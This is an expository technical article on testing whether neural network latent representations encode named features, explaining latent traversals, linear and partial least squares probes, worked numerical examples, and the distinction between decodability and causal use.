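# Latent traversals and partial least squares probes as tests of whether a representation encodes a named feature

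## Representations, named features and the two tests

Latent traversals and partial least squares probes test whether a neural network's internal representation of an input contains a property that people have named, such as the age of a face, the birth year of a person or the volume of a brain region. The representation is a list of unlabelled numbers. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts the property from these numbers. A traversal changes the numbers a little at a time and turns each altered list back into an image, a sound, a text or a measurement, so that a researcher can check whether the property has changed too. Researchers often use the two together, changing the numbers in the direction given by the probe and observing how the output changes.

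### Encoders, decoders and latent vectors

A photograph of a face 128 pixels wide and 128 high, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 49,152 numbers. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) trained one network, the encoder, to condense such a photograph into 512 numbers and another, the decoder, to produce a face from them. The list of 512 numbers is the photograph's latent vector. Each face is a point in the latent space, which is the space of all such vectors.

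The 512 numbers in the latent vector cannot record every detail of an image, so the system stores the rest in a second code, a noise map as large as the image. When Preechakul and colleagues held a face's 512 numbers fixed and drew new noise maps at random, only small details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. Changing the 512 numbers produced a different person. With both codes, the decoder reproduces the original almost exactly, scoring 0.991 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical. With a random noise map, the score drops to 0.677. Having two codes is convenient for traversals, because a researcher can change the 512 numbers while holding the noise map fixed and expect the background to stay mostly in place.

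Three families of generator recur in this work. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder returns a probability distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector, and training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image and z is the latent vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q differs from a fixed distribution p, usually a standard normal. This term pulls the latent vectors together around the origin, so a vector shifted a short way is more likely to still decode to a sensible image.

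A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other: a generator, which turns random vectors into images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator can serve as a decoder, but there is no encoder, so Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) had to leave the plain GAN out of the reconstruction tests in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. The latent vector for a real photograph has to be found by a search, which is called GAN inversion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation*, describe a class of face-editing methods that begin with it. *Pollen image manipulation and projection using latent space* describes a simple version, which generates a pollen grain from a random vector, compares it with the real picture, and looks for the vector that makes the two match.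 The match is rarely perfect, and a probe that uses inverted vectors as its data inherits the errors. In the comparison by Preechakul and colleagues, inversion into a 512-number space of the face generator StyleGAN2 scored 0.677, no better than their own decoder with a random noise map.

The face example uses a diffusion autoencoder, whose decoder starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the latent vector. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) still bases its experiments on this design, and *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to three-dimensional brain scans.

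Language models fit the scheme less neatly. At each layer, Llama 2 13B computes a vector of 5,120 numbers for every word fragment. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, treat such a vector as the model's representation of a person or a place. The layers before it then act as the encoder, and the layers after it, which turn the vector into an answer, act as the decoder.

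### The test from start to finish

A named feature is a property that people choose and label before the test begins, with a value for every example. Suppose a researcher wants to know about age. She gathers several thousand portraits of people whose ages she knows and runs each one through the encoder, which gives her a latent vector z and an age y for every portrait. She puts some of the portraits aside. On the rest she fits the probe, a linear regression

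ŷ = w·z + b

in which ŷ is the predicted age, w contains one weight for each number in the latent vector, and b is a constant. Partial least squares is one way of arriving at w. She then scores the probe on the portraits she put aside, usually by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average age. The held-out portraits matter because a regression with 512 weights has ample room to fit accidents of the portraits it was fitted on.

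The second half of the test starts from a single portrait. The researcher takes a direction u in latent space, in the simplest case w scaled to length one, and computes z + αu for a series of step sizes α running from negative to positive. The decoder turns each shifted vector into a face, and the resulting strip of faces is a traversal. She then measures age in each face using a method that was not involved in the fitting, such as a separate age estimator or a panel of human raters. She also checks for side effects, which are changes in attributes that should have stayed the same, such as pose or glasses. For yes-or-no attributes, Liu and colleagues list two common scores, both of which rely on a separately trained classifier: the share of edited images that show the target attribute, and the share in which some other attribute keeps its value.

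Applying the probe directly to the shifted vectors, without decoding them, cannot show whether the representation encodes the feature. If u is w scaled to length one, the shift adds α‖w‖ to the probe's output, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The output therefore rises steadily with α, even if the probe was fitted to random labels.

The direction of a traversal can be a linear model's weights or the line between two average latent vectors. *REECAP*, a study of ageing in the retina, fits a linear model that predicts a trait from the latent vectors of eye photographs. It then averages the vectors separately for the people with the lowest 0.1 per cent of predictions and those with the highest 0.1 per cent, and decodes points along the line between the two averages with a GAN generator. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* fits a linear classifier that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy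 people, then adds multiples of the classifier's weights to the latent vector of a scan.

### What "encoded" can mean

When researchers report that a latent vector encodes age, they may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that age can be read out of the vector. Heinzerling and Inui adopt this sense in a footnote, where "encoded" is shorthand for "easily extracted". The word "easily" matters because, as long as no two inputs share a vector, a sufficiently elaborate procedure could work out from the vector anything it could work out from the input. Without a requirement of ease, the raw pixels of a photograph would encode age as well. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that how best to quantify ease is an open question. A linear probe is one convention, under which a feature is easy to extract if a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector predicts it.

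*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. It says a representation encodes a feature if the mutual information between them exceeds some threshold, whether or not anyone could extract that information. Decodability, however, depends on a stated family of readouts and tolerance for error. Information can be present without being decodable. For example, a vector that only shifts the odds of a feature from even to 60:40 carries information about it, but no readout can predict the feature with an error rate below 40 per cent.

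A stronger claim is that shifting the vector in a certain direction changes the feature in the decoder's output. A probe score cannot establish this, because the regression does not involve the decoder. A traversal tests it directly, but only for the decoder, direction and starting vectors that the researcher tried.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the feature for its own task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding (2023) that makes such use a necessary condition for representation, always relative to a particular task, but objects that tying representation to tasks makes the concept less general. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the word "encoded" in the stricter sense. A successful probe shows that a concept is decodable, but calling it encoded requires evidence that the network uses it. One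 reason is that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and accuracy does not show which of them, if any, the network uses. "Encode" therefore means the weakest claim in one of these works and the strongest in another, so a reader has to check which is meant.

A traversal can show that a network uses a direction only if the decoder is part of that network. In a language model, the later layers help perform the task, so a shift that alters the answer is an intervention on the model's own computation. An autoencoder's decoder is also part of the network, whose task is reconstruction. If someone instead trains a decoder afterwards on the latent vectors of a network that diagnoses disease, a traversal shows how the new decoder responds to the direction, but the diagnosis might not depend on that direction. To test whether it does, researchers have to change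 the vector inside the diagnostic network and see whether the diagnosis changes.

A probe can predict a feature accurately without responding correctly when the relevant part of the input changes. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. A linear probe predicted task progress, defined as the fraction of time remaining, with an R-squared of 0.95. But when they changed the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the image the same, the probe's prediction hardly changed, which suggests that it relied on the image rather than the instruction. They call success on ordinary held-out data "weak decodability". "Strong decodability" also requires the probe to respond correctly when the relevant part of the input changes.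 Retraining at a different layer on altered instructions produced a probe that did respond, though its R-squared on ordinary data was only 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then shifted the vectors at the first layer of the network's language backbone along the original probe's direction, far enough to add a fifth of a task's progress. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions became no more like those of the later moment. This is evidence against using that direction at that layer for control, but the network may still represent progress in some other way.

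Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts black shapes on a grid and found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what the network uses. To test use, they applied activation patching, copying a vector from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checking whether the answer changed accordingly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the vectors at the same positions, yet patching one could change the answer from one to two. The probes may have done worse partly because the middle-layer vectors hold only rough information about the count. In images with more shapes, patching moved the answer towards the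 right total but did not reliably produce it.

Not every language model shows a gap between linear readout of a feature and control of the predicted words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent the broader concept that a word falls under. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable readout but weak control.

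### Where the tests came from

Both halves of the test were developed in 2015, mostly in work on image generators built mainly to make or edit pictures. *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015), by Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues, encoded a face, varied the one latent number that stood for lighting, held the others constant and decoded the result. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), a thesis on the same network, shows the elevation of a face changing smoothly while 199 other latent numbers stay fixed. The training scheme had assigned the latent numbers their roles in advance. Later in 2015, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Alec Radford and colleagues, found similar structure in a GAN trained without labels. They built a "turn" vector from averaged latent vectors of faces looking left and faces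 looking right. Adding it in steps to other latent vectors turned the faces generated from them. Averaging was necessary because arithmetic on single examples gave unstable results.

The same work includes an early example of using a probe to guide an intervention. Radford and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to find which of the generator's internal feature maps responded to windows in pictures of bedrooms, then removed the 200 maps with positive weights. The generator mostly stopped producing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place.

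Larsen and colleagues established the standard way to compute attribute vectors. They combined a GAN with a VAE, which supplied the encoder that a GAN lacks, and trained the model on 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. For each label, they subtracted the mean latent vector of the faces without the attribute from the mean of the faces with it. Adding the difference to a new face's latent vector gave the face that attribute, such as glasses or a fringe. They also found a weakness in the method. Attributes that occur together in the photographs, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, end up in each other's vectors, and making a face male tended to add a moustache.

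Research on disentanglement, which tries to make separate latent numbers stand for separate properties, uses traversals differently. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) trained a VAE without labels while encouraging its latent numbers to be statistically independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to encode a seed image, move one latent number from −3 to 3 while holding the rest fixed, and show the decoded images. In its example, an ordinary VAE spread an object's horizontal and vertical position over four latent numbers, while the β-VAE, which puts extra weight on the second term of the loss, needed two. More recently, *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) used such traversals on galaxy images. A traversal of this kind follows an axis produced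 by training, and unless the training uses labels, people name the axis after looking at the decoded images, whereas a probe starts with a named feature and labels for it.

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, had already combined a probe with a traversal. Their network predicted the next frame from five frames of a computer-generated face turning on its axis. Using data separate from the network's training set, they fitted a regression from its 1,024 hidden units to the variables used to generate each face. The r² was 0.994 for the starting angle and between 0.705 and 0.877 for four components of face shape. They then moved one face's vector along the direction fitted for a shape component, decoded it, and compared the pictures by eye with faces in which the original software had changed that component directly,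 a reference that photographs of real people do not provide. The changes in cheeks and jaw lines generally matched.

Lotter and colleagues also reported that a regression on the untrained network, with random weights, reached an r² of about 0.83, so a high score alone did not show that training had produced the representation. Nine years later, Heinzerling and Inui also ran a regression and then a shift, this time on language models. They chose partial least squares for the regression because it searches for the directions in latent space that vary most closely with the feature.

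## How partial least squares finds a direction

### Why ordinary regression is unstable

The usual way to fit a linear probe is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The variance of these weights is how much they would change if the researcher had collected different examples. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, note that least squares has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased method, but that this variance can still be large enough to make the predictions inaccurate.

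The weights are stable when examples far outnumber predictors. Otherwise, the fit varies a great deal and predicts new cases poorly (James et al., 2023, *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*). When predictors outnumber examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. A researcher would have this problem when predicting the birth years of 1,000 people from their 5,120-number latent vectors in Llama 2 13B.

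Correlation between the latent numbers makes matters worse. If two of them rise and fall together, the examples give little indication of how to divide the weight between them. For two latent numbers with variance 1 and correlation ρ, n examples and noise of variance σ² in the labels, the variance of each fitted weight is about

σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

A correlation of 0.8 makes this 2.8 times as large as it would be for uncorrelated numbers, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 50 times as large.

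*PLS Tutorial* (2013) has an example with six cases and two almost identical predictors. Least squares gives the predictors weights of 10.3 and −6.92, but changing a single entry in the data from 0.21 to 0.23 turns the weights into 2.96 and 0.28. Partial least squares (PLS) gives 1.60 and 1.62 both times. The two least-squares fits make similar predictions, because the predictors are nearly equal and the weights add up to 3.4 in one fit and 3.2 in the other. However, their directions are almost 40 degrees apart, which matters to someone who plans to shift latent vectors along the fitted direction.

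### The algorithm for one feature

The statistician Herman Wold introduced the iterative algorithm behind PLS in 1975. According to Rosipal and Krämer (*Overview and Recent Advances in Partial Least Squares*, 2006), it became a standard tool in chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, but statisticians long overlooked it and saw it as more an algorithm than a statistical model. Helland (1988) helped to change that by proving that the two versions of the algorithm then in use were equivalent and deriving an explicit formula for their predictions. The standard account is *PLS-regression: a basic tool of chemometrics* (2001), by Wold's son Svante with Michael Sjöström and Lennart Eriksson.

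Let X be a table with one latent vector per row, and let y be the column of feature values. For a single feature, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Centre the data: subtract from each column of X its mean, and from y its mean ȳ.
2. Compute the weight vector w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖. Its entry for each latent number is proportional to that number's covariance with the feature.
3. Compute the scores t = Xw, one for each example.
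4. Compute the loadings p = Xᵀt / (tᵀt), which are the coefficients from regressing each latent number on the scores. Compute q = yᵀt / (tᵀt), the coefficient from regressing the feature on them.
5. Subtract from X the part that the scores account for, replacing X with X − tpᵀ.
6. Return to step 2 with the reduced X, and continue until there are k components.
7. Predict the feature with ŷ = ȳ + q₁t₁ + … + q_k t_k.

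Step 5 makes the scores of different components uncorrelated, so each coefficient q can come from its own one-variable regression. Many descriptions also subtract the fitted part from y, but Rosipal and Krämer point out that this does not change the components when there is a single target.

The second and later weight vectors apply to the reduced X, not to the original latent vectors. To get a probe that takes an ordinary latent vector, the researcher has to combine them. With the weight vectors as the columns of W, the loadings as the columns of P and the coefficients q in a column, the finished probe's weights on the centred latent numbers are

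β = W(PᵀW)⁻¹q

PLS therefore produces several vectors that a researcher could use as a direction, including w₁, p₁ and β, and they generally differ.

The weight vector in step 2 is the solution to a maximisation problem. Among all vectors r of length one, it gives the largest squared covariance between Xr and y, which Rosipal and Krämer factor as

cov(Xr, y)² = var(Xr) · corr(Xr, y)² · var(y)

The variance of y is fixed, so a direction has high covariance with the feature if the latent vectors vary a lot along it and their positions along it correlate with the feature. Later components maximise the same covariance, but their scores must also be uncorrelated with those of earlier components (De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues, *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, 2025).

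PLS with k components is also a restricted form of least squares. Rosipal and Krämer show that β has the smallest squared error among all linear combinations of s, As, A²s and so on up to Aᵏ⁻¹s, where s = Xᵀy and A = XᵀX. Each further component adds a dimension to this space of allowed weights, and PLS matches ordinary least squares once the space includes the least-squares solution. If the latent numbers outnumber the examples, that solution usually fits the training data perfectly, whatever the labels are.

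### A worked example

Suppose a latent vector has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The feature is exactly z₁. With a very large sample, so that chance plays no part, the covariances with the feature are 1 for z₁ and 0.8 for z₂. The length of (1, 0.8) is √1.64, or 1.281, which makes the first weight vector

w₁ = (1, 0.8) / 1.281 = (0.78, 0.62)

The second latent number gets a large weight although the feature does not depend on it, simply because it varies together with z₁. The scores are t₁ = 0.78z₁ + 0.62z₂. Their variance is 1.78 and their covariance with the feature is 1.281, so one component gives

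R-squared = 1.281² / 1.78 = 0.92

z₁ alone has a correlation of 1 with the feature, compared with 0.96 for t₁. But its covariance with the feature is 1, compared with 1.281 for t₁, because the latent vectors vary less along z₁.

The coefficient q₁ is 1.281 / 1.78 = 0.72, so the one-component probe is ŷ = 0.56z₁ + 0.45z₂. The loadings are (0.72, 0.70). Subtracting 0.72t₁ from z₁ and 0.70t₁ from z₂ leaves covariances with the feature of 0.079 and −0.099. Scaled to unit length, these give the second weight vector, (0.62, −0.78). In the original latent numbers, the second scores are t₂ = 0.70z₁ − 0.72z₂, with a variance of 0.20 and a covariance of 0.126 with the feature. The second component adds 0.126² / 0.20 = 0.08 to R-squared, bringing it to 1. The coefficient q₂ is 0.62, and adding 0.62t₂ to the one-component probe changes its weights from (0.56, 0.45) to (1, 0), the least-squares solution.

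One component predicts the feature well even though it points 39 degrees away from the axis that defines the feature. The prediction error is small because the latent vectors lie mostly along the diagonal, where z₁ and z₂ are nearly interchangeable.

### Principal component regression and ridge regression

Principal component regression also replaces the latent numbers with a few components, but it chooses them without using the feature. The first principal component is the direction along which the latent vectors vary most, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. A regression then predicts the feature from the scores on the first k components.

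Principal component regression can fail badly if the feature lies along a direction with little variance. *Principal Component Regression vs Partial Least Squares Regression*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates this. It draws 500 points from a two-dimensional distribution in which the second principal component has about 7 per cent of the total variance, and defines the target as the position along that component plus some noise. On held-out points, principal component regression with one component has an R-squared of −0.026, slightly worse than guessing the mean, while PLS with one component reaches 0.658. Principal component regression reaches 0.673 with two components, because it then uses both dimensions of the data.

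The example is as favourable to PLS as it could be, because the target has no true covariance with the high-variance direction. If that direction instead supplied about 7 per cent of the target's variance, with no noise and no rescaling of the data, the first PLS weight vector would lie midway between the two principal components, and a single component would have an R-squared of only about 0.25. Low-variance directions are less of a problem for PLS than for principal component regression, but they remain a problem because the PLS criterion includes a variance term. Helland offers heuristic arguments for the more modest claim that PLS often needs fewer components than principal component regression to reach its best prediction.

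Ridge regression uses no components. It adds a penalty to the squared error, γ times the sum of the squared weights, and its solution is

β = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. With γ near zero this is least squares. With a very large γ it is almost exactly Xᵀy / γ, a tiny vector pointing in the same direction as the first PLS weight vector. Ridge regression and PLS therefore start from the same direction and end at the same least-squares solution. Ridge regression moves between them continuously as γ falls, while PLS takes k discrete steps.

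Splitting the least-squares weights into parts along the principal components of the latent vectors makes the comparison more exact. Rosipal and Krämer give the factor by which each method multiplies the part along a component with eigenvalue λ, which measures the component's variance. Principal component regression multiplies it by 1 or 0. Ridge regression multiplies it by λ / (λ + γ), which is always below 1 and smallest where the variance is low. The factor for PLS depends on both the feature and the latent vectors, and it can exceed 1. The methods compare as follows in the two-number example, where the principal components are the two diagonals.

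| Method | Factor along (0.71, 0.71), variance 1.8 | Factor along (0.71, −0.71), variance 0.2 | Weights on z₁ and z₂ | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression, one component | 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90 |
| PLS, one component | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Ridge regression, penalty of 0.2 per example | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Least squares, or PLS with two components | 1 | 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

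The more complete fits score higher here only because the example has no noise. With noisy labels and few examples, the least-squares weights are least reliable along the low-variance direction, and reducing them there can improve predictions. *Continuum Regression* (Sundberg, 2002) describes this as accepting some bias to reduce variance. It also presents a single family of methods, introduced by Stone and Brooks in 1990, that connects principal component regression, PLS and ridge regression. Ildiko Frank and Jerome Friedman compared the three in 1993 and found that ridge regression generally predicted best, though only by a little.

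Prediction alone is thus a weak reason to choose PLS over ridge regression for a probe. The advantage of PLS is that it yields an ordered set of components as well as a single vector of weights. Researchers can then test how many components it takes to predict a feature well, as Heinzerling and Inui did to describe low-dimensional subspaces in Llama 2.

### Choosing the number of components

The number of components k sets how closely the probe can follow the training data. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They divide the training examples into, say, ten parts, fit PLS on nine of them for each candidate k, and predict the tenth. After each part has had its turn, they compute the error over all n examples, which *PLS Tutorial* gives as

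RMSECV = √(Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n)

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i from a fit that left it out. The k with the lowest error wins, although many researchers take the smallest k whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, since the curve is often nearly flat around its minimum. The means for centring have to come from the nine parts alone, or information about the tenth leaks into the fit. And because the researcher has used the cross-validation error to pick k, it gives a slightly flattering picture of the chosen probe, so the final R-squared should come from examples that played no part in the choice.

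Suppose the labels in the two-number example are z₁ plus noise of variance 1. The second component removes the extra 0.08 of squared error left by the first, but estimating its coefficient from n examples adds an error of about 1/n. If the directions of the components were known in advance, the second component would be worth including only with 13 examples or more. With hundreds of latent numbers, the later components tend to have low variance and little connection to the feature, so if k is too large, the probe fits chance patterns in the training labels. Its R-squared keeps rising on the training examples but falls on new ones, and β moves towards the unstable least-squares direction.

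PLS can overfit even with a small k, because it uses the labels to construct the components. With 1,000 examples, 5,120 independent latent numbers of equal variance, and labels that are pure noise, the expected R-squared for one component is about 0.84 on the training examples and about −0.14 on new ones. This happens because every latent number has some chance covariance with the labels, and the first weight vector combines all of these covariances. Real latent numbers are correlated, which reduces the overfitting, but a one-component PLS probe still has far more freedom to fit noise than a regression on one predictor chosen beforehand.

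scikit-learn's *Cross decomposition* describes several PLS methods with different limits on k, the number of components. PLSRegression allows as many components as there are examples or latent numbers, whichever is smaller. PLSCanonical is also limited by the number of targets, so it can extract only one component for a single named feature.

### Standardising the latent numbers

Unlike least-squares predictions, PLS predictions depend on the units of the predictors. Multiplying z₂ in the example by 10 raises its covariance with the feature from 0.8 to 8. The first weight vector becomes (0.12, 0.99), almost entirely along z₂, and the R-squared for one component falls from 0.92 to 0.65. The latent vectors contain the same information as before, and two components still give an R-squared of 1.

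To prevent this, researchers often standardise the latent numbers by centring each one and dividing it by its standard deviation. The entries of the first weight vector are then proportional to correlations with the feature instead of covariances. Standardising makes sense if the scales are arbitrary. Otherwise it can do harm, because a latent number that hardly varies, and whose small variation is mostly noise, then counts as much as one the network uses heavily. Some VAEs have such latent numbers, which the decoder ignores and whose encoded means stay close to zero for every input. Cross-validation can show whether standardising improves prediction.

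After standardising, a direction found by PLS is in units of standard deviations, whereas the decoder expects the original units. Let m_j and s_j be the mean and standard deviation of latent number j, so that its standardised value is (z_j − m_j) / s_j. A step of size a_j in standardised units is then a raw step of

s_j · a_j

Prediction weights convert the other way. If β_j multiplies the standardised number, the weight on the raw number is β_j / s_j, multiplied by the feature's standard deviation if the researcher standardised the feature as well. In the example with the enlarged z₂, the standardised weight vector is (0.78, 0.62), and a step of one unit along it is a raw step of (0.78, 6.2). The raw prediction weights are (0.56, 0.045). Someone who divided where they should have multiplied would move z₂ a hundred times too little relative to z₁. The PLS method in scikit-learn has scaling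 built in, so a weight vector taken from it may need converting to raw units before it is used to change a decoder's input.

### Several features at once

PLS gives different weights when it predicts several features together than when it predicts each one separately, whereas least squares gives the same weights either way. In the joint version, often called PLS2 (the one-feature version is PLS1), y becomes a table Y with one column per feature. Each component has two weight vectors, w for the latent numbers and c for the features, chosen to maximise the squared covariance between Xw and Yc. For the first component, these are the leading singular vectors of XᵀY. All the features share the same scores, but each has its own coefficients on them.

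In the two-number example, let one feature equal z₁ and the other equal z₂. Fitting each feature separately with one component gives weight vectors of (0.78, 0.62) and (0.62, 0.78), each with an R-squared of 0.92. Fitting both features jointly gives a single weight vector of (0.71, 0.71), which is the first principal component, and an R-squared of 0.90 for each feature.

Fitting features jointly loses little when they depend on the same underlying property. If the labels are noisy, sharing components can even help, since each feature helps to locate the common direction. A joint fit works less well for a feature with a weak direction of its own, because the shared components may barely include that direction until the number of components, k, is large. Joint fits also depend on the features' units. In a joint fit of birth year and height in metres, birth year would dominate the first components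 merely because its numbers vary more, unless the researcher standardised both. Separate fits avoid this problem, because rescaling a single feature leaves its components unchanged. They are usually easier to interpret when testing whether a representation encodes one particular feature.

A researcher who has labels for a second feature may want to keep it out of the direction, for example to find a direction for age that does not also add glasses. A joint fit is no help with that, since its components covary with both features. De-Diego and colleagues, whose aim is to make predictions less dependent on attributes such as sex or race, change the criterion itself. Each of their weight vectors maximises

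cov(Xw, y)² − η · cov(Xw, a)²

where a is the attribute to avoid and η sets the strength of the penalty. Raising η pushes the direction away from latent numbers that covary with the attribute, at some cost in covariance with the feature. The penalty in this form covers only linear dependence, so an attribute can still vary with the scores in a curved way.

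## Which vector to move along

A researcher with a fitted PLS model can run a traversal along the prediction coefficients β, the first weight vector w₁ or the first loading vector p₁. With one component, β is a multiple of w₁. In the two-number example, where the feature equals z₁ and the latent numbers have a correlation of 0.8, the two-component fit gives β = (1, 0), w₁ = (0.78, 0.62) and p₁ = (0.72, 0.70).

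### What each vector describes

The coefficients β convert a latent vector into a prediction of the feature. Each coefficient is the change in the prediction when one latent number increases by one and the others stay the same. Some coefficients may be large only because they cancel out something irrelevant in the other latent numbers.

The first weight vector w₁, or the covariance direction, consists of each latent number's covariance with the feature, scaled so that the vector has length one. Dividing the covariances by the feature's variance gives the slopes from regressing each latent number on the feature, so w₁ points in the direction in which latent vectors differ on average between examples with lower and higher values of the feature. For portraits labelled with ages, this is the direction of the average change in the latent vector per extra year.

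The loadings p₁ are also slopes, but from regressing each latent number on the component's score t₁. The weights determine how much each latent number contributes to the score, since t₁ = Xw₁. A latent number with a weight of zero can still have a large loading if it varies with the score. The loadings therefore don't measure contribution, although *A Partial Fay-Herriot model for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes them as measuring how strongly each variable contributes to the component.

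The choice between β and w₁ also affects how far a traversal moves from the data. The shortest shift that raises the probe's prediction by a given amount is along β. If β is the least-squares solution, achieving the same increase along w₁ takes a longer shift but keeps an average latent vector as typical of the data as possible. Typicality is usually measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average while allowing for correlations. In the example, raising the prediction by two units from the average leads to (2, 0) along β and (2, 1.6) along w₁, which are 3.3 and 2.0 standard deviations from the average, respectively.

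### Two examples with opposite results

Suppose the decoder in the two-number example draws a face whose age increases with z₁ and whose hair gets greyer as z₂ increases. Shifting along β = (1, 0) makes the face older without changing its hair. Shifting along w₁ also makes the hair greyer, by 0.8 units for each unit of age, because older people in the data have greyer hair. A researcher who wants to see what older people typically look like may prefer w₁, but β is the right choice for changing only age.

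Now suppose that age and lighting are independent, each with variance 1, and that the encoder mixes them:

z₁ = age + lighting, z₂ = lighting

The coefficients (1, −1) predict age perfectly, since subtracting z₂ removes the lighting from z₁. But shifting a latent vector by (1, −1) also lowers z₂, so the face gets darker by one unit while age rises by two. The covariances with age are 1 and 0, so the first weight vector is w₁ = (1, 0). Shifting along w₁ changes only age, but a probe with this single component has an R-squared of 0.5, because half of the variance of z₁ comes from lighting. The loadings are (1, 0.5), even though z₂ has no weight in the score, and shifting along them raises age and lighting equally.

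The two problems can occur together. Both β and w₁ have side effects if the encoder mixes age and lighting as before and older people also tend to sit in brighter light, with a correlation of 0.8. The table shows how much the other property changes per unit of age gained, with β taken from the two-component fit.

| Vector | Grey hair correlated with age | Lighting mixed into z₁ | Lighting mixed in and correlated with age |
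|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients β | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First weight vector w₁ | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| First loading vector p₁ | +0.98 | +1 | +1.04 |

A general rule explains these results. Let a be the shift that raises age by one unit and changes nothing else, and let b be the corresponding shift for the other property. The prediction must ignore the other property, so β is perpendicular to b and lies along a only if a and b are perpendicular. The covariance direction is proportional to a + ρb, where ρ is the correlation between the two properties, so it lies along a only if the two properties are uncorrelated in the data.

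So neither vector is right in general, and a researcher cannot tell which is right in a given case from the latent vectors and age labels alone. Take the latent vectors and ages from the example with independent lighting, but suppose the decoder uses z₁ − z₂ to set age and z₁ + z₂ to set the width of the smile. Moving along (1, −1) then changes only age, while moving along (1, 0) also widens the smile. The data and the fitted PLS model are the same as before. To decide between the vectors, the researcher has to decode the shifted latent vectors or have labels for the other property.

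### Weights and patterns in brain decoding

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain recordings. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish, for example, imagined movements of the left and right hands, and often took a large weight on an electrode as a sign of relevant activity at that electrode. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, which has the same structure as the lighting example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, another records only the heartbeat, and the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1.

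In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ only in the first channel, but noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, even though it has no information about the class on its own. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

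Haufe and colleagues call a vector that extracts a signal a filter, and a vector that describes how the signal appears in the measurements a pattern. For a single filter w with output ŝ, they derive the pattern as

a = Σw / var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. This is the set of slopes from regressing each measurement on the filter's output. In PLS, applying the formula to w₁ gives the loadings p₁. Applying it to the least-squares coefficients gives the covariance direction. With independent lighting, for example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

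With least squares, then, a researcher can find the pattern without fitting the probe, by computing each latent number's covariance with the feature. With a penalised regression or a PLS fit that stops early, the probe's pattern can differ from these covariances. The loadings (1, 0.5) in the lighting example are 27 degrees away from the right direction because the one-component score is half lighting. Haufe and colleagues warn of this kind of error, and suggest using the filter's accuracy on new data to help judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting.

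In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, a distractor was much stronger than the signal and overlapped with it in one corner of the grid. The weights of logistic regression classifiers correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. Penalising the weights made them look simpler but left large weights in a corner that contained only the distractor. Each channel's covariance with the class matched the true pattern as well as the converted weights did. Using each channel's correlation with the class instead lowered the match to 0.87, because that correlation shrank wherever the distractor was strong.

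The last result applies to standardised PLS, where w₁ is built from correlations. Converting w₁ into a raw step turns the correlations back into covariances, so the direction is the same as without standardising. A researcher who skips the conversion moves along the vector of correlations, which is less accurate.

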